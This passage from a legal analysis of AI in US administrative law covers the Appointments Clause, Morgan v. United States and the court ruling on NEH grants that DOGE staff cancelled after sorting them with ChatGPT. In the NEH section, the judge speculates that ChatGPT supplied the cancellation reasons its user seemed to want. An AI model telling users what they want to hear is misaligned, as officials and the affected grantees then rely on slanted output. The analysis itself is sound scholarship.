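The argument for this rule is that an official who could have stopped a decision can be blamed for it. If the director lets a bad patent ruling stand, critics can hold the director and the president responsible. Before *Arthrex*, the director could truthfully say that the law left no choice. Judges also have little basis for deciding how many cases a busy official should reopen.

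The objection is that a power gives the losing party very little if nobody uses it. A director with thousands of decisions to supervise might never learn about the bad ones, and voters are unlikely to punish a president for a patent ruling they never heard of. The Court's answer is reasonable for the Appointments Clause, which concerns who may hold authority. It does not mean that an official may leave a power unused when a statute requires that official to exercise judgment. Gerry Adams's detention was unlawful even though William Whitelaw was a properly appointed minister.

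The rule may not cover every kind of decision. Duffy and Mascott (2021), in *Executive Decisions After Arthrex*, point out that the Court limited its holding to adjudication (deciding cases). They conclude that a principal officer therefore did not have to supervise some core executive decisions, such as whom to investigate. *Braidwood* has since applied the same reasoning to a body that decides no cases. Still, an agency could argue that *Arthrex* does not require the director's supervision when software only chooses which companies to inspect.

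When software itself decides cases, a superior's right of review is of little use unless the superior can find out what the system is doing. If an agency's model rejects 5,000 benefit claims overnight, the agency head's legal power to reverse every rejection would probably satisfy *Arthrex*. But to use that power, the head needs a record of the decisions, a way to spot the unusual ones, and time to act before people lose their benefits.

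### Whether a model can be an officer

Legal scholars have written very little about AI and officer status. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, lists accountability, transparency and fairness as the concerns raised by government algorithms. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, has used the Appointments Clause to oppose a proposal for a private body to regulate AI companies. Lawyers therefore have to argue mainly from what judges and scholars have written about human staff.

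The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, has described the test in terms of people. *The Test for Determining "Officer" Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) concluded that "individuals" need an appointment only if they meet both parts of the test, and *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) referred to "a person" who would hold the position. Software that issues fines might well exercise significant authority, but it holds no post, draws no salary and can't take an oath, and the public can't blame it or vote out whoever chose it. The word "individuals" is weak evidence by itself, since the Office had no reason to consider software. The better reason to think a model can't be an officer is that the Clause is a method for choosing people and holding others responsible for the choice.

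One possible conclusion is that the Clause does not apply to the model, and that only the appointment of the official who uses it matters. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a similar view of human assistants, accepting that employees who merely assist officers, or act as their agents, need no appointment of their own. Gelblum, in *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices*, goes further, arguing that even an agent with significant delegated power is not an officer if the agent acts for a properly appointed one. Gelblum relies on early American practice, in which tax collectors could appoint deputies and remained responsible for their deputies' acts. If a human deputy can issue a decision in an officer's name, the same reasoning could extend to software.

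Gelblum's argument applies only if a statute permits the delegation and a properly appointed officer currently holds the post from which the power comes. Suppose the head of the pipeline regulator resigned and the agency's system kept issuing fines under authority the head had delegated. On Gelblum's view the fines would be invalid, because there would no longer be an officer in whose name anyone could issue them. A judge might also doubt that a statute allowing delegation to an "employee" covers a computer program.

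The main objection to leaving the model outside the Clause is that agencies could use software to avoid the Clause. If the SEC had replaced Elliot with a model, Lucia would have had no appointment to challenge, even though no appointed person had heard the case. In 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel rejected a similar move, arguing that Congress could not hand supervision of the Justice Department to a contractor and then say that no office existed. Other laws would limit the SEC, including the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires administrative law judges for hearings it governs, but agencies make many decisions without such hearings.

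The other conclusion is that the Clause applies to the person who configures and runs the system. Someone who writes the model's instructions, sets its thresholds and chooses when to update it can affect every later case. That resembles making rules, which *Buckley* treated as significant authority. If the job is continuing, whoever holds it looks like an officer even if they never see an application.

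The agency would reply that this person is an employee carrying out the head's policy. The strength of that reply depends on who chose the criteria, as with the pipeline regulator's fines. If the person works for the vendor, the private nondelegation doctrine would apply instead.

A person who has the power but no formal post is harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service describes this as an open question, and litigants have raised it over Elon Musk's role in DOGE, whose staff were behind the cancelled humanities grants. On one reading of *Lucia*, only someone in a position established by law can be an officer, so a person without such a position would escape the Clause. The D.C. Circuit said in 2012 that it would be "anomalous" if officials could avoid the Clause because nobody had formally created their positions. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2025) argues in a brief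 in the Musk litigation that a president who creates an office without Congress violates the Clause and gains no exemption from it.

Applying the Clause to the person behind the system serves its purpose better, because that person can make choices and answer for them. It would probably invalidate few systems, though. An agency head could appoint the person in charge, where Congress allows it, or approve the system's criteria and keep the power to overrule its decisions. Litigants would gain most where neither had been done. They would also need a suitable remedy. Kagan sent Lucia to a new judge partly because the old one would probably reach the same result, and rerunning the same model on the same file would be even less of a new hearing than returning to the same judge.

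### A model of the president's preferences

So far the worry has been that subordinates have too much independence. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raises the opposite worry in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), a lecture at the University of Toledo. He argues that AI could give a president close control over nearly three million civilian employees. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, and supporters of the unitary executive theory infer that the president must control everyone who exercises it. Until now no president has had that control in practice, because one person can't follow what hundreds of agencies are doing.

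In Rozenshtein's scenario, the White House trains a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies run memos and draft decisions through the model to check them against what the president would probably want. The model can supply a presidential "opinion" on a wetlands permit or an organic food label that the president has never thought about. Aides keep it accurate by showing the president a sample of its decisions and recording the response. Rozenshtein sees an early sign of this in DOGE's use of an AI model to review federal employees' replies to an email about their jobs.

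In Rozenshtein's scenario, Senate-confirmed officials would have to clear their decisions with the software, which reverses the arrangement in *Arthrex*, where an appointed superior had to be able to review the adviser. The Supreme Court's reasoning about accountability seems to support the scheme, since it would align more decisions with an elected president's wishes. But the software would predict what the president would say, not pass on an instruction, so even a lawyer who believes that the president may direct every official could object that nobody with authority had considered the wetlands permit. The aides who tuned the model would have great influence over agencies, and the Appointments Clause argument about people who run AI systems could apply to them.

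In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation with Rozenshtein, Jack Goldsmith questions whether the scheme would work, because a president's preferences can be unstable. He gives the example of a US strike on a boat off Venezuela, after which Donald Trump said he would not have wanted the second strike that a commander had ordered. Rozenshtein concedes that AI would help least with such prominent decisions, where advisers already work hard to guess what the president wants. He expects it to matter more for the many minor decisions that no political appointee is watching.

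Goldsmith also asks what happens to deliberation. When agencies argue with one another, they bring up facts the president didn't know, and a model of the president's existing views might leave those facts out. Rozenshtein replies that whether government needs human deliberation is an empirical question, and warns against assuming that people contribute something to it that AI can't. That answer is incomplete because, although a model might weigh new facts well, a system built to match the president's current preferences isn't designed to change the president's mind.

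On alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, Rozenshtein argues that a president's model needs only to be more faithful than the existing chain of human subordinates. Goldsmith doubts that the government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein largely agrees when it comes to the whole executive branch, but thinks an agency could already score every asylum application with a model and adjust the model to approve more or fewer people. He adds that making a president even 10 percent more powerful would be a major change.

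Their sharpest disagreement is about whether tighter control would be bad. Goldsmith points out that voters elect the president, not the bureaucracy, and doubts that the result would be dictatorship if the model obeyed the law. Rozenshtein answers that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will follow the law. He also asks people to imagine a president they oppose using the same tool. In the lecture he proposes that Congress authorise powerful AI systems before agencies deploy them and require a human to take part in critical decisions, though he concedes that this could become rubber-stamping.

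## Whether the official must consider the evidence in person: Morgan v. United States

After *Arthrex*, an agency head can satisfy the Appointments Clause without reviewing any cases, as long as the head has the power to review them. But when Congress requires a hearing before a decision, the person who decides must consider the evidence and arguments presented there. The leading American case on how much of this the decision-maker must do in person, *Morgan v. United States*, concerned the cost of selling cattle in Kansas City and reached the Supreme Court four times between 1936 and 1941.

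### The one who decides must hear

The Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921 allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to cap the commissions of market agencies, firms that bought and sold livestock at the stockyards, if he found "after full hearing" that their rates were unreasonable. In an inquiry that began in 1930, an examiner took the testimony, and Rexford Tugwell, as acting secretary, heard the lawyers' arguments in March 1933. Three months later the Secretary, Henry Wallace, signed an order lowering the rates. The agencies filed fifty suits, alleging that Wallace had not heard or read any of the evidence or considered their briefs, and that he knew only what his staff had told him in private.

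The trial court struck out these allegations. The government defended the ruling, warning that agencies would be unable to function if every losing party could question officials about how carefully they had thought. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) and ordered the government to answer the allegations. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." He reasoned that judges treat an agency's findings of fact as conclusive because they assume that the officer who made them weighed the evidence, so an officer who has not considered the evidence is not entitled to that deference.

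The government argued that Congress had given the power to the department as a whole, so one official could hear the case and another decide it. Hughes rejected this. If Wallace had handed both the hearing and the decision to an assistant secretary, the only question would have been whether he could lawfully delegate them. Instead, the official who heard the arguments took no responsibility for the order, which Wallace issued, allegedly without having heard any of the case himself.

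Hughes allowed an examiner to take the testimony and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, but the officer still had to "consider and appraise the evidence" that justified the findings. The order's statement that Wallace had given the record "careful consideration" was not conclusive, because otherwise an official could satisfy the statute "by mere assertion".

### What the Secretary had read

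Wallace then testified about how he had decided the case. The examiner had finished taking evidence before Wallace took office, and the transcript ran to about 10,000 pages, with another 1,000 pages of statistics. Wallace kept the record on his desk and read parts of it to get the general sense. He took home and read the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, and he discussed the proposed findings with department staff several times. He described the order as "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the Bureau of Animal Industry, the part of the department that had presented the government's case.

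In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court was willing to assume that Wallace had understood the evidence well enough, but it struck down the order because the Bureau had written the 180 findings and the market agencies first saw them when they received the order. Wallace had signed the findings with a few changes to the rates. Hughes compared this to a judge who privately lets one side's lawyer write the findings and adopts them without showing the other side.

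The Court was satisfied with a modest amount of reading, which helps an official who relies on summaries. But the ruling also lets people object without proving what the official read. Suppose an agency's enforcement staff have a model draft findings against a company, and the official adopts them. If the company never had a chance to answer the case in the draft, it can rely on the 1938 decision, just as it could if a person had written the draft.

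### The end of questioning

The remaining dispute was over more than half a million dollars that the agencies had charged above the 1933 rates while the case went on. Wallace held new proceedings and set the same rates for that period. The agencies called him to court again and questioned him at length about how he had studied the record. They also asked about a memorandum he had disregarded, in which one of his officials raised points in their favour.

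In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new rates and ended such questioning. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that "the Secretary should never have been subjected to this examination". Examining a judge this way, he added, would be "destructive of judicial responsibility".

In 1936 the Court had based the duty on a comparison with a judge, and it now used the same comparison to excuse the official from proving that he had carried out the duty. Litigants can't question a judge about whether she read the briefs, so they couldn't question Wallace either. They could still argue from the documents. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, noted that the new findings kept nearly every cost figure from 1933 unchanged to the fourth decimal place, although the agencies had shown that their costs had risen. He thought Wallace had plainly ignored the change. The majority pointed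 to passages in the findings about the growing use of trucks and the smaller loads of animals, and concluded that he had weighed the change. Courts will usually give the benefit of the doubt to an official whose written reasons mention an objection.

### When courts look behind the decision

Lawyers call this benefit of the doubt the presumption of regularity. Judges assume that officials have properly done their jobs unless someone shows otherwise.

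The U.S. Supreme Court limited the *Morgan* rule against questioning officials about how they reached a decision in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Congress had barred the Secretary of Transportation from funding a highway through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary approved a six-lane road through a park in Memphis without explaining why no other route would do. Residents and conservation groups claimed that he had merely relied on the judgment of the city council. The government answered with sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit.

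In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court held that the presumption of regularity did not shield the Secretary of Transportation's decision from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review". That review had to rest on the full record before him at the time, not on explanations written afterwards. Because he had made no formal findings when he decided, the trial judge could require the officials involved to testify. Where such findings exist, a challenger must make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before officials can be required to testify about their reasoning.

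In 2019, challengers met that standard. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. After the lawsuit began, the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record. These showed that Ross had wanted the question from his first weeks in office, that his policy director thought a policy director's task was to "find the best rationale", and that Ross's department had helped write the Justice Department's request. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and the U.S. Supreme Court sent the decision back. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted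 the agency's sincerity.

Even in that case, Ross never had to testify, and the Court thought the trial judge had ordered evidence from outside the record too early. The Court also held that Ross could reject the Census Bureau's recommendation, because Congress had given the choice to him and not to the Bureau's experts.

Both exceptions are of limited use against an official who signs without reading. *Overton Park* mainly helps when an agency has failed to explain itself, and the census case when the explanation is false. An official who adopts a sound explanation written by someone else has done neither. A challenger also needs strong evidence of misconduct to get access to the people and papers that might supply such evidence. The duty to consider the evidence is real, as the government's losses in 1936 and 1938 showed, but since 1941 a breach has been hard to prove.

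### A hundred thousand comments

Agencies make most federal rules through a different procedure, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, considers them and publishes a final rule with an explanation called the preamble. It must respond to significant comments, roughly those that would call for a change in the rule if they were right.

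Suppose an agency proposes requiring speed limiters on all heavy trucks and receives 100,000 comments. At 150 words each, they total 15 million words, which would take one person about 25 working weeks to read. An AI model condenses them to 20 pages, and the agency's head reads only those.

The agency head has probably done enough, because *Morgan* allowed subordinates to sift the evidence even where Congress had required a full hearing. The Administrative Procedure Act requires less, since it says "the agency" must consider the comments without naming who must do it. Most of the 100,000 comments may also add little, since fifty thousand copies of one letter raise the same points as one copy. Brookings explains that the laws on rulemaking generally do not require agencies to weigh public opinion, and that agencies read comments for substantive and technical information.

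If employees, not the model, had written the 20-page summary, the head could ask them about the comments, and they would remember some that they had left out. Wallace met repeatedly with people who knew the record, and he read the agencies' own briefs. With the model, possibly no one has read most of the comments. But a team facing 15 million words would skim, while the model processes every comment and can answer the head's follow-up questions at any hour. An official who checks its answers against the original comments may learn more than one who relies on a tired staff.

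Hughes's phrase about "competent" subordinates suggests a further requirement that an agency have some basis for thinking its model is good at the task, such as a test in which employees compare a sample of comments with the summary. Such a test measures general accuracy, but a random sample of 500 would have only a 1 in 200 chance of including any particular comment. To catch a single important objection, the agency would do better to remove duplicates and have people read the long comments and those with attachments.

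Now suppose that an engineer at a small brake company has sent in test results showing that the speed limiter can switch off automatic emergency braking on older trucks. The model's summary mentions only that "some commenters raised concerns about older vehicles". What happens next depends on the preamble:

- If it never mentions the braking problem, the company can put its comment next to the preamble and show the court that the agency failed to answer. It doesn't need to know what the head read. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) the Supreme Court suspended enforcement of an ozone pollution plan against the states and companies that had challenged it, because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not given a reasoned answer to comments about what would happen if some states dropped out.
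- If employees found the comment separately and answered it well, the rule will probably survive, even though the head never heard about the brakes.
- If a model also wrote the agency's responses, the preamble may contain a fluent paragraph on the braking tests that no official has thought about. The company can still attack the paragraph if it is wrong. If it is merely plausible, the company will have trouble showing that anything went missing.

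In the last case the agency has complied on paper with the duty to respond, and under the presumption of regularity courts assume it did the rest properly. *Overton Park* encouraged officials to write down their reasons by sparing those who did from having to testify. That trade made sense when writing a detailed explanation forced somebody to work through the problem, but it makes less sense when a model can write the explanation in minutes.

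### AI in federal rulemaking

American agencies have begun to use AI in this way, and sorting comments is the best-documented use. A Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) describes a generative AI tool that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation's AI plans describe agents that categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Sorting by sentiment doesn't fit the legal duty well. The brake engineer might support speed limiters in general, and a tool that filed the comment under "supports" would be correct but would hide the part that the agency has to answer.

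Drafting is more controversial. In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini. It relied on department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. According to notes of a January meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

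The department did not comment, and two senior technology officials in the administration doubted its claim to be leading the government's effort. One called it "very much a marketing thing". There is good evidence of the plan, but it is less clear how far the department has carried it out. The Treasury has been more open. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury reported a tool that can pick out regulations to rescind and draft the documents. DOGE staff had similar ambitions, and a presentation leaked in July 2025 proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. One DOGE associate, Christopher Sweet, pitched a tool called SweetREX to the housing department. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, the housing department has not said whether anyone used it.

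Tech Policy Press may overstate the case when it argues that models would make decisions under the Transportation plan, not merely support them. An official who has already chosen the policy and uses Gemini to write it up has made the decision. But in the December demonstration, the presenter typed in keywords for a topic suggested by someone in the audience and got back what looked like a proposed rule. An agency that worked that way would be letting the model choose which problems to address and how strict to be, and its staff would only be editing the result. Like the pipeline regulator with its vendor's fines, the agency is safest if it settles those questions before using the model.

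Skerry (2026), writing for Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. That would exclude even a tool that groups identical letters, which seems hard to justify when the alternative is staff skimming thousands of pages. The case against using models to justify a rule is stronger, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to reason their way to the rule.

There seem to be no reported lawsuits challenging a particular federal rule because AI helped write it. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) suggests why. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that a litigant would first have to know which rules an agency drafted with AI. Agencies don't disclose this, and readers can't reliably tell from the text. Dooling argues that the presumption of regularity adds to the secrecy.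 The public has never known which employees wrote which parts of a rule, but that was tolerable as long as people could assume the agency controlled the writing. In Dooling's view AI "undermines it completely". That goes too far for a rule whose staff have checked every line. But an outsider can't distinguish that rule from one nobody checked, and a court that applies the presumption will treat them alike.

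### What prompts and logs record

In 1938 the Supreme Court knew how Wallace had worked only because he described it in testimony. An official who uses an AI system may leave a record without anyone having to testify, because the system can store the instructions it was given, the summary it returned, and which of the original comments the official opened and when.

These records could help either side. An agency accused of rubber-stamping could show that its head had opened 300 comments and asked the model a dozen specific questions about brakes. A challenger might find that the head had the summary open for four minutes and never opened a comment, although the preamble said that the agency had carefully considered them all. Under the 1936 decision, such a statement is not conclusive, and a log that contradicted it might amount to the strong showing of improper behaviour that later cases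 require. Even so, a log shows only that a document was on the screen, and an official who read the comments on paper would leave no trace of having done so.

Obtaining the records is harder. Litigants got the ChatGPT prompts behind the cancelled humanities grants and the chats of Krafton's chief executive through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. But in a challenge to a federal rule, a judge normally looks only at the record the agency compiled. The agency will say that prompts are like a judge's notes, and that reading them means probing an official's mind, which the 1941 decision forbids.

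That argument is fairly strong for the prompts. Officials often try out ideas they later drop, and the Supreme Court accepted in the census case that they may arrive with a preferred policy and ask staff to find support for it. A prompt to "write the best case for repealing this rule" would prove little without other evidence that the stated reasons were false.

The argument is weaker for the 20-page summary. *Overton Park* requires courts to review what was before the Secretary when he decided, and the summary was nearly all this agency head had. The agency could reply that the summary is an internal memorandum like any other, but a staff memorandum usually draws on people who have read the comments. If nobody has read them, a judge who sees only the 100,000 comments would be reviewing a record that no one at the agency had used. Putting the summary in the record would also let the brake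 company show where its objection disappeared.

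## ChatGPT and the cancelled US humanities grants

The fullest public account of officials using an AI model to reach decisions comes from a lawsuit over grants to historians, museums and writers. On 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal trial court in Manhattan struck down the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The evidence included emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the DOGE staff who had sorted the grants with ChatGPT, so it shows far more about how the decisions were made than a signed letter would.

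### A Chair who decides on a council's advice

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to fund research, teaching and public programmes. It gave the power to award grants to the agency's Chair, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The National Council on the Humanities, made up of the Chair and 26 private citizens whom the president appoints, reviews applications and makes recommendations. The Chair may not approve or reject an application before receiving the Council's recommendation, unless the Council takes unreasonably long. For requests of $30,000 or less, the Council may let the Chair decide first, and it reviews the decision afterwards.

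The NEH Chair must wait for the council's recommendation but can then depart from it. Congress was stricter with the National Endowment for the Arts, whose head may not fund an application that its council has rejected.

Congress wrote much less about cancelling a grant. Recipients must report on their spending and their projects. If the Chair determines that a recipient has substantially failed to serve the grant's purposes, the Chair may count that against later applications, stop the recipient from using the NEH's name, or require a disclaimer on anything published. A general federal regulation lets an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the NEH for roughly two decades, could recall only a couple of cancellations, and those involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

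### Keywords and a one-line prompt

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a label for efforts to include groups that institutions have historically left out. In February he told agency heads to review their grants within 30 days, in consultation with DOGE. NEH staff reviewed the awards made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

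Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. He and Cavanaugh worked from short descriptions in a spreadsheet and read none of the applications.

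Fox then gave ChatGPT the description of each grant that NEH staff had rated not applicable, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a "Yes" or "No" and an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. He copied the explanations into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale".

The words "at all" set a low bar, and many applicants had described their projects as open to everyone. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a whaling museum's new pavilion because the description promised an "inclusive" experience. It also answered "Yes" for a scholarly edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome, recordings of Boston Pops concerts, and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel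 grants, and supplied them. That is speculation, and ChatGPT did answer "No" for some projects. The wording of the prompt alone could explain many of the odd results.

McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason. The cancellation lists held about 1,477 grants, so roughly 400 were cancelled without a DEI label. Only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Joe Biden survived, among them editions of the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Cavanaugh had started by sending the agency a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants", and the acting Chair understood the aim to be a "clean slate". A "Yes" was enough to cancel a grant, since Cavanaugh agreed that no DEI grant could be kept, but a "No" offered little protection. For many projects, ChatGPT may have supplied a reason for a cancellation that would have happened anyway.

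### "It's your decision"

Michael McDonald, the acting Chair, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, and testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel. On 31 March Fox wrote to him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer that he "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not applied any such pressure, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

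The next day McDonald asked Fox to spare the projects whose "DEI Rationale" showed no connection with DEI, adding, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". McDonald had the legal power to decide, and Fox and Cavanaugh were supposed to be his advisers, but they rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters and, with McDonald's agreement, typed his name in place of a signature. Fox sent the letters from an email account outside the agency. One NEH division director wrote afterwards that "this was not an agency decision".

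### What discovery changed

Scholarly societies, the Authors Guild and seven grant recipients sued in May 2025. That July, McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations because she found the plaintiffs likely to win their free speech claim. She was not persuaded that they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had acted beyond its legal powers. At that stage the plaintiffs had letters in the acting Chair's name, and McMahon had no detailed evidence about DOGE's role or ChatGPT.

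The government then produced 27 documents as the record of the decision, all from the NEH. None showed who had chosen which grants to cancel or by what criteria, and none mentioned AI. Judges usually rely on an agency's record and avoid probing officials' reasoning, but this record omitted the materials behind the decision. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest and to make NEH officials and DOGE staff available for questioning. The government handed over about 3,700 more documents. The ultra vires claim, which had looked weak in July 2025, succeeded in May 2026.

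According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a summary of the court file, McDonald had used the messaging app Signal and set his messages to delete themselves within days, so some were lost. The plaintiffs asked McMahon to presume that the lost messages would have hurt the government. She refused because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court. McDonald had written "it's your decision" in an email, which survived. If he had written it on Signal, the plaintiffs would have found it harder to disprove the government's claim that he made the decision.

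### The claim that the Chair decided

A federal court can stop officials from acting beyond their legal powers (ultra vires) even when no statute provides for a lawsuit, but the Supreme Court allows this only in narrow circumstances. Plaintiffs must show that Congress has not barred review and that they have no other adequate way to obtain it. They must also show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear prohibition.

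McMahon found this a simpler case than most because Congress had given DOGE no power over the grants that it could have misread. President Trump had created DOGE by executive order, and his orders told its teams to "advise" agency heads. In a dispute over DOGE's records, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McMahon held that an executive order could not in any case supply a power that Congress had given to somebody else.

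The government therefore needed to show that McDonald had made the decisions. His name was on the letters, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon looked at how much power he had in practice. Fox prepared the lists, which included a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust that McDonald had never asked to cancel. When McDonald tried to save some projects, Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. When lawyers asked him why DOGE had kept a grant for entries in an encyclopedia of Virginia and cancelled others like it, he did not know. McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf" and wrote that a decision-maker who cannot explain such differences is not exercising meaningful authority.

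This may be the government's best chance on appeal. McMahon decided the case without a trial, and at that stage a judge is not supposed to resolve genuine conflicts of evidence. She set McDonald's testimony aside because the documents contradicted it so thoroughly. An appeals court could think that testimony from the official who held the power should have been heard at trial. But the government would still have to explain his email, and even Wolfson conceded that it was "hard to reconcile" with the idea that McDonald had the final say.

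McDonald, the agency head, looked at some of the rationales and objected, but the recommendations took effect anyway, so this was not rubber-stamping in the usual sense. The government would have had a much stronger argument if he had been free to refuse the lists and had approved them without reading them, because it could then have relied on *Consumers' Research*.

### Whether the government can blame ChatGPT

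The ultra vires holding is about which people had the power to decide. McMahon dealt with the status of ChatGPT's output mainly in her two constitutional holdings.

Under the First Amendment, the government may choose its own message, and Congress may choose which activities to pay for. But when a programme supports private people's speech, officials may not withdraw the money because they dislike the views expressed. McMahon found that NEH grants support private speech, partly because grantees own their work and the agency's terms have them state that the views in it are not necessarily the NEH's. The government cited cases in which the Supreme Court had allowed it to deny subsidies for lobbying and for abortion as a method of family planning. McMahon held that those cases were different because Congress had written the limits itself, whereas it had told the NEH to support work reflecting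 the "diversity and richness" of American culture. She also held that the government penalised political association by cancelling grants because a previous administration had awarded them.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint, and that Fox had used it only to bring out the context of each grant. McMahon compared this to lawyers blaming ChatGPT for invented citations. "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT," she wrote. DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could identify an answer that he had reviewed and rejected.

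Attribution matters most where ChatGPT's results were absurd. Viewpoint discrimination depends on why officials acted, and it is doubtful that anyone in the government thought an edition of Roman laws expressed a view about inclusion. McMahon found the forbidden motive in the choice to ask whether each grant related to DEI and to cancel those that did. It made no difference that many of the labels were wrong. She relied on a 2016 Supreme Court case about a public employer's mistaken belief about an employee's politics, which supports the view that officials can violate the First Amendment by punishing someone for an opinion that the person does not hold.

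This reasoning is persuasive when officials chose, instructed and followed the tool. It would be harder to apply to a vendor's system whose criteria the agency had never seen, because the officials might not have chosen the forbidden criterion. McMahon's emphasis on adoption suggests that the agency would still be responsible for the classifications, but a plaintiff would have more trouble proving a motive.

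### Race in the model's explanations

Under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, the government can classify people by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion only if it shows that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is very hard to do. The test for classifications by sex is somewhat less demanding.

Fox's keyword list included several of these categories. His ChatGPT prompt mentioned none of them, so ChatGPT applied them through its own understanding of DEI. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explaining that the event had significantly affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed, because "It's focused on a singular race." When a lawyer asked whether he had done anything to ensure that ChatGPT's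 idea of DEI would not discriminate by race, he said no.

The problem was especially clear with two projects about veterans. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognise their contributions. It answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature, because the programme "focuses on veterans".

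McMahon held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". An official who lets a model interpret a vague word is therefore responsible for the interpretation, including parts the official never considered.

The government denied that it had classified anyone by a protected characteristic, so it argued that the cancellations needed only a rational connection to a legitimate goal. It named several goals, including reducing waste, rewarding merit and following an elected president's priorities. McMahon answered that race does not measure merit or waste, and that DOGE had never compared the merit of any projects. She concluded that the cancellations failed even this lenient test.

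The government might do better arguing that DOGE sorted projects by topic, not people by race. A white historian studying the Colfax Massacre would have lost the grant too. McMahon treated cancelling a project because it concerned Black people as a racial classification, and she spent little time on the difference between a project's topic and the race of the people involved. Her conclusion is easiest to defend for projects such as the Chinese American veterans' discussions, where the participants belonged to the group the project concerned.

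The plaintiffs also benefited from the explanations Fox had requested. In hundreds of cases the spreadsheet listed race, sex or another protected trait as the reason for the label. If the model had returned only a score, the plaintiffs would have had to rely on statistics, and under equal protection law a statistical disparity is not enough without proof of discriminatory purpose. An agency could reduce the risk of losing such a claim by not asking its model for reasons, but it would then find it harder to give a reasoned explanation of its decisions.

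### The claim that McMahon left undecided

The plaintiffs also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must examine the relevant information and give a satisfactory explanation for its actions. Complaints about DOGE's method fit this claim best, since nobody defined the key term or read the applications, and the reasons were a sentence long. McMahon severely criticised all of this but did not rule on the claim.

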